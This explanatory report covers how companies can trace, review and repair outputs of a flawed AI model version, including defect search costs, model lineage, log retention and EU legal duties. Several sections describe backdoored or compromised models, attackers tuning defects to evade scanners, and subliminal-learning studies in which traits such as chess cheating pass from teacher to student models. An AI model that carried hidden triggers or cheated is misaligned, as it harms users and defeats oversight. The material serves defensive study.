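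If investigators can describe the defect precisely, they should usually search for it directly. Suppose that 20 of the flawed version's 100 files contain a particular security hole, and no other files do. A scanner for that hole finds 90% of the cases and wrongly flags 1% of sound files. If its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the company can expect roughly these results:

| Search | Files flagged | Files with the hole among them | Completeness | Precision |
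|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author classifier | 590 | 19 | 95% | 3% |
| Defect scanner | 118 | 18 | 90% | 15% |
| Files flagged by both | 23 | 17 | 86% | 75% |

The scanner gives reviewers a fifth as many files to read and misses only one more hole. Using both looks best only because the example assumes that nobody else made the same mistake. In a real code base, other models and people will have left the same hole in other files, which also need fixing, so a company should use the classifier to decide which files to check first, not to exclude any.

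A defect also tends to survive editing better than an author's style does. Renaming the variables in a web application hides its author's habits but leaves an unprotected admin page exposed. An edit that removes the pattern a search looks for has often repaired the defect too, in which case missing the file does no harm.

Even when a flaw marks every artifact from its source, some of those artifacts may not be practical to exploit. Nemec and colleagues found 447 keys from Infineon's flawed library on GitHub, but only 237 were of a length they could practically break. They estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing, while a 4096-bit key was out of reach. An owner with many flagged keys could sensibly replace the breakable ones first.

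Publishing a test also helps attackers find weak targets. The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, released their testing tools on 16 October, and published the full attack method two weeks later. Software makers used the months before October to prepare updates. An AI provider that discovers a recognisable security hole in code its model wrote should similarly have a repair ready before it publishes the pattern, although an eight-month delay would be hard to justify if attackers already knew about the hole.

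Searching for the defect fails when it isn't visible in the artifact. A rejected loan application looks the same whether the model misread the applicant's income or read it correctly. The slightly worse code caused by Claude Code's brevity instruction has no common pattern to search for. A poisoned model is the most serious case, because investigators may not know what the defect is. Without records, they would have to identify artifacts by the model that produced them, using a classifier that an attacker could mislead by training the model to imitate another's style. Providers could at least make that search possible by keeping a large, labelled sample of each version's outputs after they withdraw the version.

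## Which affected artifacts must be re-checked, and how far does the search go?

Most of the artifacts on a list of suspects are usually sound, whether the list came from good records or from a classifier, so a company has to decide which to examine first and when to stop. It also has to consider what the trace missed, such as copies of the flawed code in other projects and models built from the flawed one.

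### From a list to a repair

The work goes best in this order:

1. Preserve the evidence. Copy the flagged artifacts and their records before anyone edits them, and pause any automatic deletion. Save the search itself too, because providers revise their dates, as Anthropic did in September 2025.
2. Rank the items by the harm a defect in them could do. A payment page comes before a script that one employee ran once.
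3. Check a random sample to estimate how common the defect is.
4. Re-check the remaining items, or withdraw them unchecked if that is cheaper. Changing a suspect password takes a few minutes, so it isn't worth working out whether a model chose it.
5. Notify the people who rely on the defective items.
6. Verify the repair. Look at the software that is actually running, since a corrected file does nothing until somebody deploys it. Don't rely on a newer model from the same family to write the correction, because it may repeat the mistake.

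Ranking affected items by raw usage counts can mislead. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public GitHub code for the names of 16,977 models that a security database had flagged on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. One reason for a flag is that a model file can run hidden code on the computer that loads it. Only 3,757 of the models (22.1%) appeared in any repository, so somebody working through the list could have left the other 13,220 until later. The most-mentioned model, with 976 mentions, was a test model that developers use mainly in automated checks. A sentiment classifier with 594 mentions was more urgent, because 82 public web applications also referred to it. The search didn't cover private code, so a model with no mentions may still be in use.

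### The cost of checking 50,000 outputs

Suppose a trace identifies 50,000 outputs, 400 of which (0.8%) are defective, and a reviewer costs $20 per output. The company could review them all, or it could first run an automated screen, such as a security scanner, and review only what the screen flags. If the screen catches 90% of the defective outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the 49,600 sound ones, reviewers get 360 defective outputs and 2,480 sound ones.

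| Approach | Outputs reviewed | Cost | Defects found | Cost per defect found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 50,000 | $1,000,000 | 400 | $2,500 |
| Review what the screen flags | 2,840 | $56,800 | 360 | $158 |
| Then review the rest as well | 47,160 | $943,200 | 40 | $23,580 |

The screen misses 40 defects, and the last row shows the cost of finding them. That cost is worthwhile only if an undiscovered defect would cost the company more than about $23,580 on average. A security hole that exposes patients' records could plausibly cost that much, but a clumsy paragraph in a newsletter would not.

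Most lists contain both kinds of output, so the company should first divide the list by harm. If 2,000 of the outputs handle logins or payments, reviewing them all costs $40,000, and screening the other 48,000 leads to about $54,500 of further review, for a total of about $94,500. If defects are spread evenly, this finds only about two more than screening the whole list, but none of the 38 it misses is in the login or payment code.

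Sampling costs even less, but it supports weaker conclusions than people tend to expect. A random sample of 300 outputs costs $6,000. If none is defective, the defect rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. But 1% of 50,000 is 500 outputs, more than the 400 defects in this example. At the true rate of 0.8%, a sample of 300 would contain no defects about 9% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take a defect-free sample of about 3,000 outputs. That would cost $60,000, more than reviewing everything the screen flagged.

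Sampling is also a poor way to check the screen. Only 40 of the 47,160 outputs that pass it are defective, so a sample of 300 would probably contain none. A better check is to mix 100 outputs with known defects into the list and count how many the screen catches.

### Compromised versions

These calculations assume that defects are accidental and occur roughly at random. An attacker who has compromised a model can make defects rare and place them where they do the most damage.

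In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) built a harmless example, a model that answered in French on 23.5% of prompts containing certain female names and never when the prompt contained a male name or no name. Suppose that 50 of the 50,000 prompts contained an attacker's trigger and the model reacted to it at the same rate. About 12 outputs would be defective, and a random sample of 300 would have a 93% chance of missing them all. The company would correctly conclude that the defect rate was under 1%, but all 12 defects could be in a bank's payment code.

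The 90% catch rate isn't safe to use either. The company measured it on defects it already knew about, and an attacker can test new defects against the public scanners before planting them.

A company with a compromised version should therefore rank outputs by the worst harm each could cause, regardless of how likely a defect seems, and replace the top group without waiting to find a defect. If rewriting an output costs $200, replacing the 2,000 login and payment outputs costs $400,000, about seven times as much as reviewing everything the screen flagged across the whole list. A bank might reasonably pay that, but a hobby project would not. The company can leave the remaining outputs in place for now and keep the evidence. If investigators later recover the trigger and the prompts were saved, a text search will find the outputs whose prompts contained it.

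### Copies of the code

Flawed code can spread to other projects as a dependency or as a copy. Package dependencies are listed in a file, so a project's developers can find the flawed package and install a corrected release. If they copied twenty lines instead, nothing links their project to the original, and they won't hear of the correction.

Packaged software also contains copies. A container image bundles a program with everything it needs to run, so repairing the source code doesn't change images already built from it. Nguyen and colleagues found 185 packages, mostly container images, from repositories that referred to flagged models. The automation tool Activepieces, for example, uses the sentiment classifier in a plug-in and publishes images built from that code. A company that corrects its code therefore has to rebuild its images and find out who runs the old ones.

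Once reviewers have confirmed a defect, they can search for the defective passage itself in all the company's own code and in public repositories. They can't search other companies' private code, so the practical course is to publish the pattern once a repair is ready and let those companies search.

### Copies of the weights

A provider can't recall weights that people have downloaded, as with DeepSeek-R1. In a consensus report from Singapore on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say the risks from released weights spread irreversibly, and they list tools for tracing harmful open models among the priorities.

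*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) contains the largest map of how models descend from one another. It covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and links each fine-tuned, quantised or merged version or adapter to the parent its uploader named. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 documented descendants over five generations. Only 18 came directly from the original, of which 13 were quantised copies with no descendants and five were fine-tuned models. The other 128 all descended from two of those five. An investigator who checked only the direct descendants would find 12% of them. Some lineages in the data are nearly 40 generations deep.

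This map is incomplete because it shows only what uploaders declared in an optional field that nobody verifies. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent, although some of those have none to declare. Documentation also gets worse from parent to derived model. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's description was on average about half as long as its parent's. Cesarano and Monperrus add that a model can have several parents in different organisations, which existing formats for signed build records can't represent.

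Investigators can fill some of these gaps by comparing the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 MB of a typical model's 15 GB of weights, always at the same positions, and compares them with the weights of 37 well-known base models. On one of its measures, where identical weights score 1, a quantised copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. In a small test on 15 models with documented origins, the tool identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find and made no false matches in the other 107 comparisons.

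Merged models are harder, but most merging methods come close to a weighted average, which makes them solvable. If a merged model m combines models x and y, which both descend from a base model b, then at every position

m − b ≈ p × (x − b) + q × (y − b)

where p and q are the shares of x and y. Subtracting b matters because x and y are nearly identical before the subtraction, and what remains is only what each one's own training changed. With half a million positions and two unknowns, a computer can solve for p and q easily. For one merge with a published recipe, the tool's answers were within 0.011 of the true shares.

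An investigator also needs to know which of two related models came first, since a flaw passes from parent to child. If a fine-tuned model is flawed, its parent and siblings may be fine. *Witness Overlap* (2026) presents a method that correctly identified the parent in all 37 links across three model families, even after the researchers rounded every weight to 8 bits. For a merged model, the method can detect descent from a shared ancestor but not which models were merged.

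A full search of the text-generation models on Hugging Face is feasible. The site hosted 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, of which 441,895 were labelled for text generation, according to *Spanner* (2026). Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes to scan a model with seven billion weights. If all the text models were that size, one computer could scan them in about 20 months, or 20 computers in about one month. The search would still miss copies on private servers.

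A descendant of a flawed model doesn't necessarily have the flaw. A quantised copy almost certainly does, because its weights are rounded versions of the original's, but in a descendant that was trained further, the flaw may have been removed or made worse. For a known defect, the simplest test is to give the descendant the prompts that exposed the flaw in the original. If the descendant fails, the people who used it need to trace its outputs too. If the original had a backdoor with an unknown trigger, this kind of test can't show that a descendant is free of it.

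### Traits passed on through training data

Comparing weights doesn't help with distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that their method can't detect it.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which goes like this:

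1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
2. Throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on about 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

After training only on numbers, the student often names cats far more than it did before. Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect with code and written reasoning, but it generally did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

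Searching for the defect itself works well when tracing a flaw in code, but here the training data doesn't contain the defect, so inspecting the data wouldn't reveal a problem.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only to 12.9% without the system prompt used in training. The effect appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small adapter, and disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights, so they called it an artifact of LoRA.

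In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later produced subliminal learning while training all the weights of a small model, so calling it an artifact is too strong. It also passed between different models, though weakly. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. Between two different architectures, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

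The model that answered in French learned to do so from a teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. More worrying traits can spread the same way. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a student on numbers from a teacher they had steered to cheat at chess, and the student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A backdoor in a flawed version could therefore reach a model whose developers had carefully filtered their data.

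In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how long a trait lasts by building chains of ten models, each trained on numbers from the one before, starting from a teacher that preferred owls. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, compared with under 1.3% for the original model. With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, so a safety test using that prompt would have missed the trait, but their internal activity still shifted in the teacher's direction on every prompt. The researchers chose two of the three chains because the teachers in those chains produced a lot of usable data, so typical chains may pass the trait on less well.

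Testing a student is also hard because developers may not know what to test for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can pick up both the teacher's trait and related ones. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing methods of preventing the transfer require knowing which trait to block.

The record of a model's training should name every model that helped produce it, including those that wrote none of the data. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misaligned behaviour passed from a teacher model to a student even though the teacher only scored text that the student had written, so a search of the training data for the teacher's outputs would find none.

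These experiments used data from a single teacher, which usually had the same base model as the student. Vo and colleagues say it is an open question whether a trait survives when a model learns from many sources. There is good reason to worry about a student that a developer deliberately trained on a compromised model's outputs, and much less about a model whose web training data included a few of them.

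### Deletion orders

US regulators have extended remedies for misused data to the models trained on it. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures for facial recognition without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the data and any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" with it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2021). Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) quotes the FTC's acting chair, Rebecca Slaughter, who reasoned that companies should give up the benefits of unlawful data as well as the data. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid later had to delete shoppers' images and the algorithms developed from them, according to EPIC's *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*.

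The phrase "in whole or in part" sets no minimum, which makes the rule simple to apply. Applying it only requires knowing whether the company used the photos to develop a model, not how much they contributed. A company can determine whether it used them in its own models if it kept training records.

The rule is harder to apply outside one company. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and said it had also deleted the models trained on them. It is unknown whether other models derived from the deleted ones are still in use.

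Deletion orders are a useful precedent for a model that a company deliberately trained on a compromised model's outputs, but they fit accidental flaws less well. The FTC wanted to take away an unlawful benefit, so it didn't matter whether Everalbum's models worked properly. A model trained on a flawed version's outputs, however, may be lawful and work properly. If the rule covered every model trained even "in part" on those outputs, it would reach most later models, because a popular model's text is all over the web. The orders also didn't address decisions people had already made using the models.

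### Where to stop

A search can reasonably stop at different points for different kinds of descendant:

| Descendant of the flawed version | What to do | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Copied code | Search for the defective passage | When no copy is in use, or at other companies' private code, after publishing the pattern |
| Quantised copy of the weights | Treat as flawed | When its users have replaced it |
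| Fine-tuned or merged model | Test for the defect under the system prompts people really use | When it passes, unless the original had a backdoor |
| Student trained mainly on its outputs or scores | Test as above, and for related traits; retrain if the teacher was compromised | When it passes, if the flaw was accidental |
| Model with some of its outputs in scraped web text | Nothing specific | Immediately, unless ordinary testing finds the defect |

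Within each row, investigators should weigh the effort of finding one more defect against the harm it could do, as with the 40 defects that the screen missed. They can also skip artifacts that can no longer hurt anyone, such as a program nobody runs or a decision that a person has since remade from scratch.

The company should record where it stopped the search and why. If a flaw that looked accidental later turns out to be an attacker's work, the company will need a list of the fine-tuned models that passed their tests so it can re-check them.

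## How long must the records be kept?

A company can reopen an old search only if it still has the records, and artifacts often outlast their records by years. A program may run for a decade, but the provider typically keeps its log of the call that produced part of the program for about a month. Weak keys from Debian's faulty software were still in use 16 years after the flaw became public.

### The traceable share

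The traceable share is the proportion of a flawed version's outputs whose records still exist when somebody discovers the flaw. Suppose the version produced outputs evenly over T days, somebody discovers the flaw D days after the first output (with D at least T), and each record lasts R days. Then

traceable share = (R − (D − T)) ÷ T

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1.

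On the day of discovery, the record of the last flawed output is D − T days old, and the record of the first would be D days old. Only records up to R days old still exist, so they cover R − (D − T) days of production. Dividing by T gives the share of the production period that is still on record.

For example, suppose a version produced flawed code for 180 days and a researcher discovered the flaw 90 days after production stopped, so T is 180 and D is 270. Records kept for 183 days, about six months, cover 93 of the 180 days, or 52% of the outputs. Records kept for 30 days cover none of the outputs, because the newest record expired 60 days before the discovery. Tracing every output would require keeping records for 270 days.

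Some of the flaws that came to light in 2025 and 2026 give these results, counting to the first public explanation:

| Flaw | T (days) | D (days) | 30-day records | 55-day records | 183-day records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouting | 30 | 35 | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Code: lower default effort | 34 | 50 | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 15 | 28 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
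| DeepSeek-R1: insecure code | 304 | 304 | 10% | 18% | 60% |
| Example above | 180 | 270 | 0% | 0% | 52% |

Two months of records would have been enough for the faults Anthropic found itself, but not for the DeepSeek-R1 flaw, which outsiders took ten months to report. A backdoor could easily stay hidden longer.

The formula assumes the flawed outputs were spread evenly, which they rarely are. Most of Claude's misrouting happened after 29 August 2025, near the end of the window, so 30-day records would have covered more than 83% of the affected requests. If a flaw is worst in a version's first weeks, the formula overestimates the share of affected requests that the records cover.

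Once the oldest records start to expire, each day of delay loses the records of another 1/T of the outputs. A customer with 30-day logs who paused deletion on 9 September, when Anthropic posted its first notice about the misrouting, would have kept logs for 83% of the window. Waiting for the full postmortem on 17 September would have cut that to 57%. A provider that suspects a fault should therefore ask customers to stop deleting logs even before it knows the exact dates, since customers lose almost nothing if the suspicion is wrong.

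A search that has to match the provider's log with the deployer's can go back only as far as the log kept for less time. A deployer that keeps request IDs for ten years gains little from them if, after 30 days, the provider deletes its records of which servers handled each request.

### What the rules require in December 2026

The EU AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep logs for at least six months, but this rule doesn't apply yet. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the text, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December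 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, kept the six-month minimum. But they allow the European Commission to limit some of the Act's duties, including the provider's duty to keep logs, for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to name those products.

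The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to log events "over the lifetime of the system", but it doesn't require anyone to keep each entry for that long. If a version served customers for 13 months and turned out to be flawed seven months after its retirement, all its logs could already have been deleted without anyone breaking the Act.

Providers must keep technical documentation for much longer, until ten years after the system goes on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. These documents describe the system's design and testing, so an investigator in 2036 could use them to learn how a hiring program worked, but not which applicants it had rejected.

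Older industries keep records of individual items for far longer. American hospitals must keep transfusion records for ten years, and a 2002 EU directive requires data linking a donor to a patient to be kept for 30 years. When the FDA orders a manufacturer to track a device to each patient, the manufacturer must keep the tracking records for the device's useful life.

| Rule | What must last | Minimum period | In force in December 2026? |
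|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logs | Events in high-risk systems | 6 months | No |
| EU AI Act, documents | Design and testing of high-risk systems | 10 years after market entry | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Technical documents | 10 years after the last unit goes on the market, 15 for implants | Yes |
| US device tracking | Location of each tracked device | Useful life of the device | Yes |
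| US hospital rules | Transfusion records | 10 years | Yes |
| EU blood directive | Data connecting donor and patient | 30 years | Yes |
| China's labelling measures | Logs of who received content without a visible label | 6 months | Yes |

Most AI content falls outside China's six-month record-keeping rule, which applies only when a user asks for content without a visible label and the provider agrees. The rule is meant to let someone find out later who received that content.

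The device-tracking rule is the best one to copy for AI artifacts, because nobody has to guess in advance how long an artifact will last. A company could keep the provenance record of a piece of code until it has deleted the code and no customer runs a release containing that code.

### What the main providers keep

Providers choose their API log periods mainly to catch misuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with a few exceptions. Its technical documentation, *API and data retention*, says that by default the company doesn't keep conversations at all, except for certain powerful models. Given this difference, it is safer for customers to assume that Anthropic no longer has last week's answers.

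OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Its Responses API also stores each response for at least 30 days unless the customer turns this off. Google keeps Gemini API prompts and outputs for 55 days to detect misuse, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

| Provider | Default period for prompts and answers | Can customers opt for no retention? |
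|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | By arrangement, but normally not for Fable and Mythos models |
| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days for abuse logs; at least 30 for stored responses | With OpenAI's approval |
| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | Customers can turn off their own logs, which are separate |
| Google, cloud platform, most Google models | Up to 90 days, for flagged prompts only | Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default |

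Under zero data retention, the provider stores no prompts or answers after returning the response, but Anthropic and OpenAI make exceptions. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possibly showing child sexual abuse. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists several extra steps that Google Cloud customers must take to get zero data retention.

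Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required data from the company's most capable models to be kept for 30 days, even for customers who had negotiated no retention. Anthropic says some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt to find one that works. A fault like the 2025 misrouting is also much easier to see across many requests than in one. The policy concerns misuse, though, and the data is deleted after 30 days unless Anthropic has flagged the content or is legally required to keep it.

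Customers can keep their own logs for longer. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs that belong to the developer and last 55 days by default, though the developer can choose 7, 14 or 28 instead. Google has turned these logs on by default for projects created since 26 October 2026 that use its main text-generation interface. Logs saved to a dataset have no set expiry date, so a developer who hears of a flaw can copy the relevant logs into a dataset and keep them as long as necessary.

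For organisations that monitor their staff's use of Claude through Anthropic's Compliance API, Anthropic stores the transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on employees' machines for six years by default. With these transcripts, a company could have found every session affected by the lost-reasoning bug long after the 30-day logs had gone, but it would also have held six years of its programmers' conversations.

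### Privacy against retention

Full logs contain whatever people typed, which can include medical histories, salaries and passwords. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose and to keep it only as long as necessary. People can also ask a company to erase their data, though it can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. The possibility that a model might prove flawed is a weak reason to keep everyone's conversations for ten years.

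The AI Act doesn't override these rules. Its six-month minimum doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise, and the 2026 amendments repeat that the Act doesn't affect the GDPR. But erasure can harm the person who requests it. If an employer deletes an applicant's records on request and the screening model is later found to have misread certificates, the employer can't tell the applicant about the mistake. Employers should explain this before acting on such a request.

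In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. The order covered most ChatGPT accounts and API customers, but not Enterprise accounts or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI argued that the order broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. A district judge upheld the order in June.

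The parties later agreed to end the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue saving data for accounts the publishers had identified. Wang then ordered it to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

OpenAI's objection was reasonable, since people who delete a conversation expect it to disappear. The case also weakens the argument for keeping full logs to trace flaws, because a company that keeps them only for that purpose may still have to hand them over in an unrelated lawsuit. Customers with zero data retention were safe because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

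### Keeping a small record

A workable compromise is to delete the conversation on the normal schedule and keep a few fields that link the artifact to the model: the artifact's hash, the request ID, the model version, codes for the serving configuration and the date. Zero data retention does not have to prevent this. OpenAI's version excludes customer content from the abuse logs, and the company classifies metadata without customer content separately, as system data.

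The deployer should keep the record with the artifact. The deployer already holds the code or the report, so the provider doesn't need to keep a second copy. The record needs the file's location or a document number as well as the artifact's hash, because the hash stops matching after the first edit.

If the provider returns the configuration code with each answer, it can delete its request log and outputs can still be traced. It has to keep only a history of which weights, software and settings each code referred to, and when. That history contains nothing about customers, so the provider can keep it permanently. Without such a code, the provider must keep its request log for as long as any customer still uses an output, which is harder to justify under privacy law.

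Even a small record shows when an employee was working and how often they used AI. If the deployer is an addiction clinic, the fact that somebody used the service on a certain night is sensitive. A request ID can also lead back to an account. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* acknowledges that its route receipts can contain sensitive details about users, and includes an optional field that marks each receipt as short-lived, ordinary, regulated or under an audit hold.

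A hash can't be turned back into the original text, but if the text is short or predictable, anybody with the hash can find the text by hashing guesses until one matches. Suppose an employer stores the hash of a one-line decision that contains an employee's name and either "approved" or "refused". With 10,000 employees there are only 20,000 possible lines, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in under a second. The same method would recover Claude's guessable passwords.

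A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so an outsider with the list of hashes can't test guesses. The company can store the key separately from the hashes and use it only during a trace. If it destroys the key, the hashes become useless to everyone, which is a convenient way to erase many of them at once.

Companies can also remove secrets from a fuller record without making it look tampered with. When Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric software removes a secret, it adds a signed statement saying so, without revealing the secret. In a test with 14 types of planted credential, it removed all 14 and left nine harmless lookalikes in place. These were small tests with known secrets, and personal details in ordinary prose are much harder to recognise than an access key.

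The small record's main weakness is that it leaves out the prompts. Without them, a company couldn't search for a backdoor's trigger and would have to treat every output from the flaw window as suspect. A bank might therefore keep full prompts for its payment code and small records for everything else.

### Keeping the model itself

Investigators can use an old model long after the logs are gone, provided someone has kept its weights. They can send it new prompts to learn how often it makes a newly discovered mistake and what the mistake looks like, or use it to produce labelled examples for an author classifier.

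In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were research, users' attachment to particular models, the behaviour of models that face replacement, and the possible welfare of the models themselves. The promise also helps with tracing flaws, though Anthropic didn't mention this. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the steps went beyond anything at other AI companies.

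Customers can lose access to a model even if its weights are preserved. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to a retired model fail. It retired Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 between 12 and 14 months after the dates in their names. By 5 August 2026, less than 11 months after publishing its 2025 postmortem, it had retired all five models in that postmortem. A customer who now finds an odd answer from Sonnet 4 in its files can't ask Sonnet 4 the same question through Anthropic's API.

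Other providers also expect customers to move off retired models and services. Microsoft takes model versions on its platform through stages from preview to retirement and tells customers to test replacements. OpenAI shut down its Videos API on 24 September 2026. Its documentation had given customers 48 hours to download each video, followed by 30 days of retention in abuse-monitoring logs, so those logs should also have been deleted by December.

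Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number. That is a fair reason not to serve every old model to the public, but testing one for a suspected flaw would take only hours or days of computing. A provider could offer such tests to customers or outside investigators without reopening the model to everyone. Anthropic has said it hopes to make past models available again but has not set a date.

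Anyone can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights. This makes DeepSeek-R1 impossible to withdraw, but it also means researchers will still be able to test it in ten years. A compromised version should stay archived even after everyone has stopped using it, because investigators may need the weights to recover the trigger.

Even with the right weights, rerunning an old prompt may not reproduce the old answer, as Zhu and Zhang's repeated requests showed. Customers have less control over this in Anthropic's newest API version, which no longer accepts `temperature`, the setting for how randomly tokens are chosen. Anthropic's promise covers weights, so it would help with a flaw like the guessable passwords, but not necessarily with the 2025 compiler fault, which depended on the server software in use at the time. A provider that wants to re-test serving faults has to archive the software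 build and settings too.

Rerunning a model version is better for measuring how often a flaw appears than for judging a single output. If a version puts a security hole in 5% of its answers to a certain prompt, one rerun will miss it 95% of the time, while 60 reruns have about a 95% chance of showing it at least once. Reviewers can use the result to decide whether that kind of output deserves a check, but they have to read a particular file to find out whether it has the hole.

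Software can repeat an old agent session exactly only by reusing the model's stored answers instead of asking the model again. Ardebili's program did this in ten test scenarios without live model calls, but only two ran to the end, because the program couldn't supply the stored results of the agents' tools. Such a replay also needs the full text of every answer, which a company that keeps only small records will have deleted.

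## Who has the duty to trace, notify and repair?

As of December 2026, no law in the EU or the United States appears to require an AI company to find everything that a flawed model version produced. Laws on faulty AI mostly require companies to repair or withdraw the system, and contracts mostly make the customer responsible for the outputs. Some rules, including those on personal data and medical devices, do cover outputs already produced.

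### What each party can see

Suppose the employer whose screening model misread licence certificates had bought its program from a software company. The program calls a model through a cloud platform, and a fourth company developed the model. Each party has only part of the information needed to find the affected applicants. The table also includes a publisher of open weights, a developer that lets anyone download its model.

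| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, software and servers behind each request, while its logs last | What became of the answer, or who the final customer is when a reseller stands between them |
| Cloud reseller | The account, time and model name for each call | The provider's internal changes, and what the answer was for |
| Product builder | Its prompts, settings, releases and customers | Which servers produced an answer, and what customers did with it |
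| Deployer | The files and decisions it kept | Often, which model the product uses |
| End user or affected person | The answer or the decision | Nearly everything else |
| Publisher of open weights | The files it released, and perhaps a download count | Who runs them |

The AI Act also calls the product builder a "provider", meaning the provider of the hiring system rather than of the model. "Builder" here always means that company.

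Builders are in a particularly awkward position because they answer for a system whose most important part they can't inspect. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that a builder who reaches a model through an API typically has no access to the model supplier's logs. A builder may also be unable to name all its indirect suppliers. Suppliers, in turn, may not know which AI systems use their services. For example, the operator of a search engine may have no idea that an AI agent has just used it to assess a job applicant, because the connection exists only while the agent is running.

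### The AI Act's duties

The AI Act's main duties on faulty systems apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or built into medical devices. A general coding assistant is not normally high-risk, so these duties would not have covered the Claude Code faults or DeepSeek-R1's insecure code.

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires builders to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall any system they have reason to think breaks the Act. They must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, they must investigate the cause and notify the authorities. The article doesn't mention outputs. In the hiring example, the software company could comply by correcting its program and telling the employer it had done so, without anyone looking for the rejected applicants.

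An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the builder's duties under the European Commission's *Article 25*, even if it didn't intend to, because it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. The chatbot's original provider must then cooperate, which under the 2026 amendments explicitly includes telling the new builder about "known limitations and failure modes". This should arguably cover a flaw that the provider discovers a year later, since the builder's duties continue after the system goes on the market, but the text isn't explicit about it. The provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a line in its terms of use might be enough.

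Article 25 also requires a builder and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and help the suppliers will give. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explicitly added AI models to the list of supplies and made breaches of this duty subject to fines. This agreement is the most natural place the Act provides for a tracing clause.

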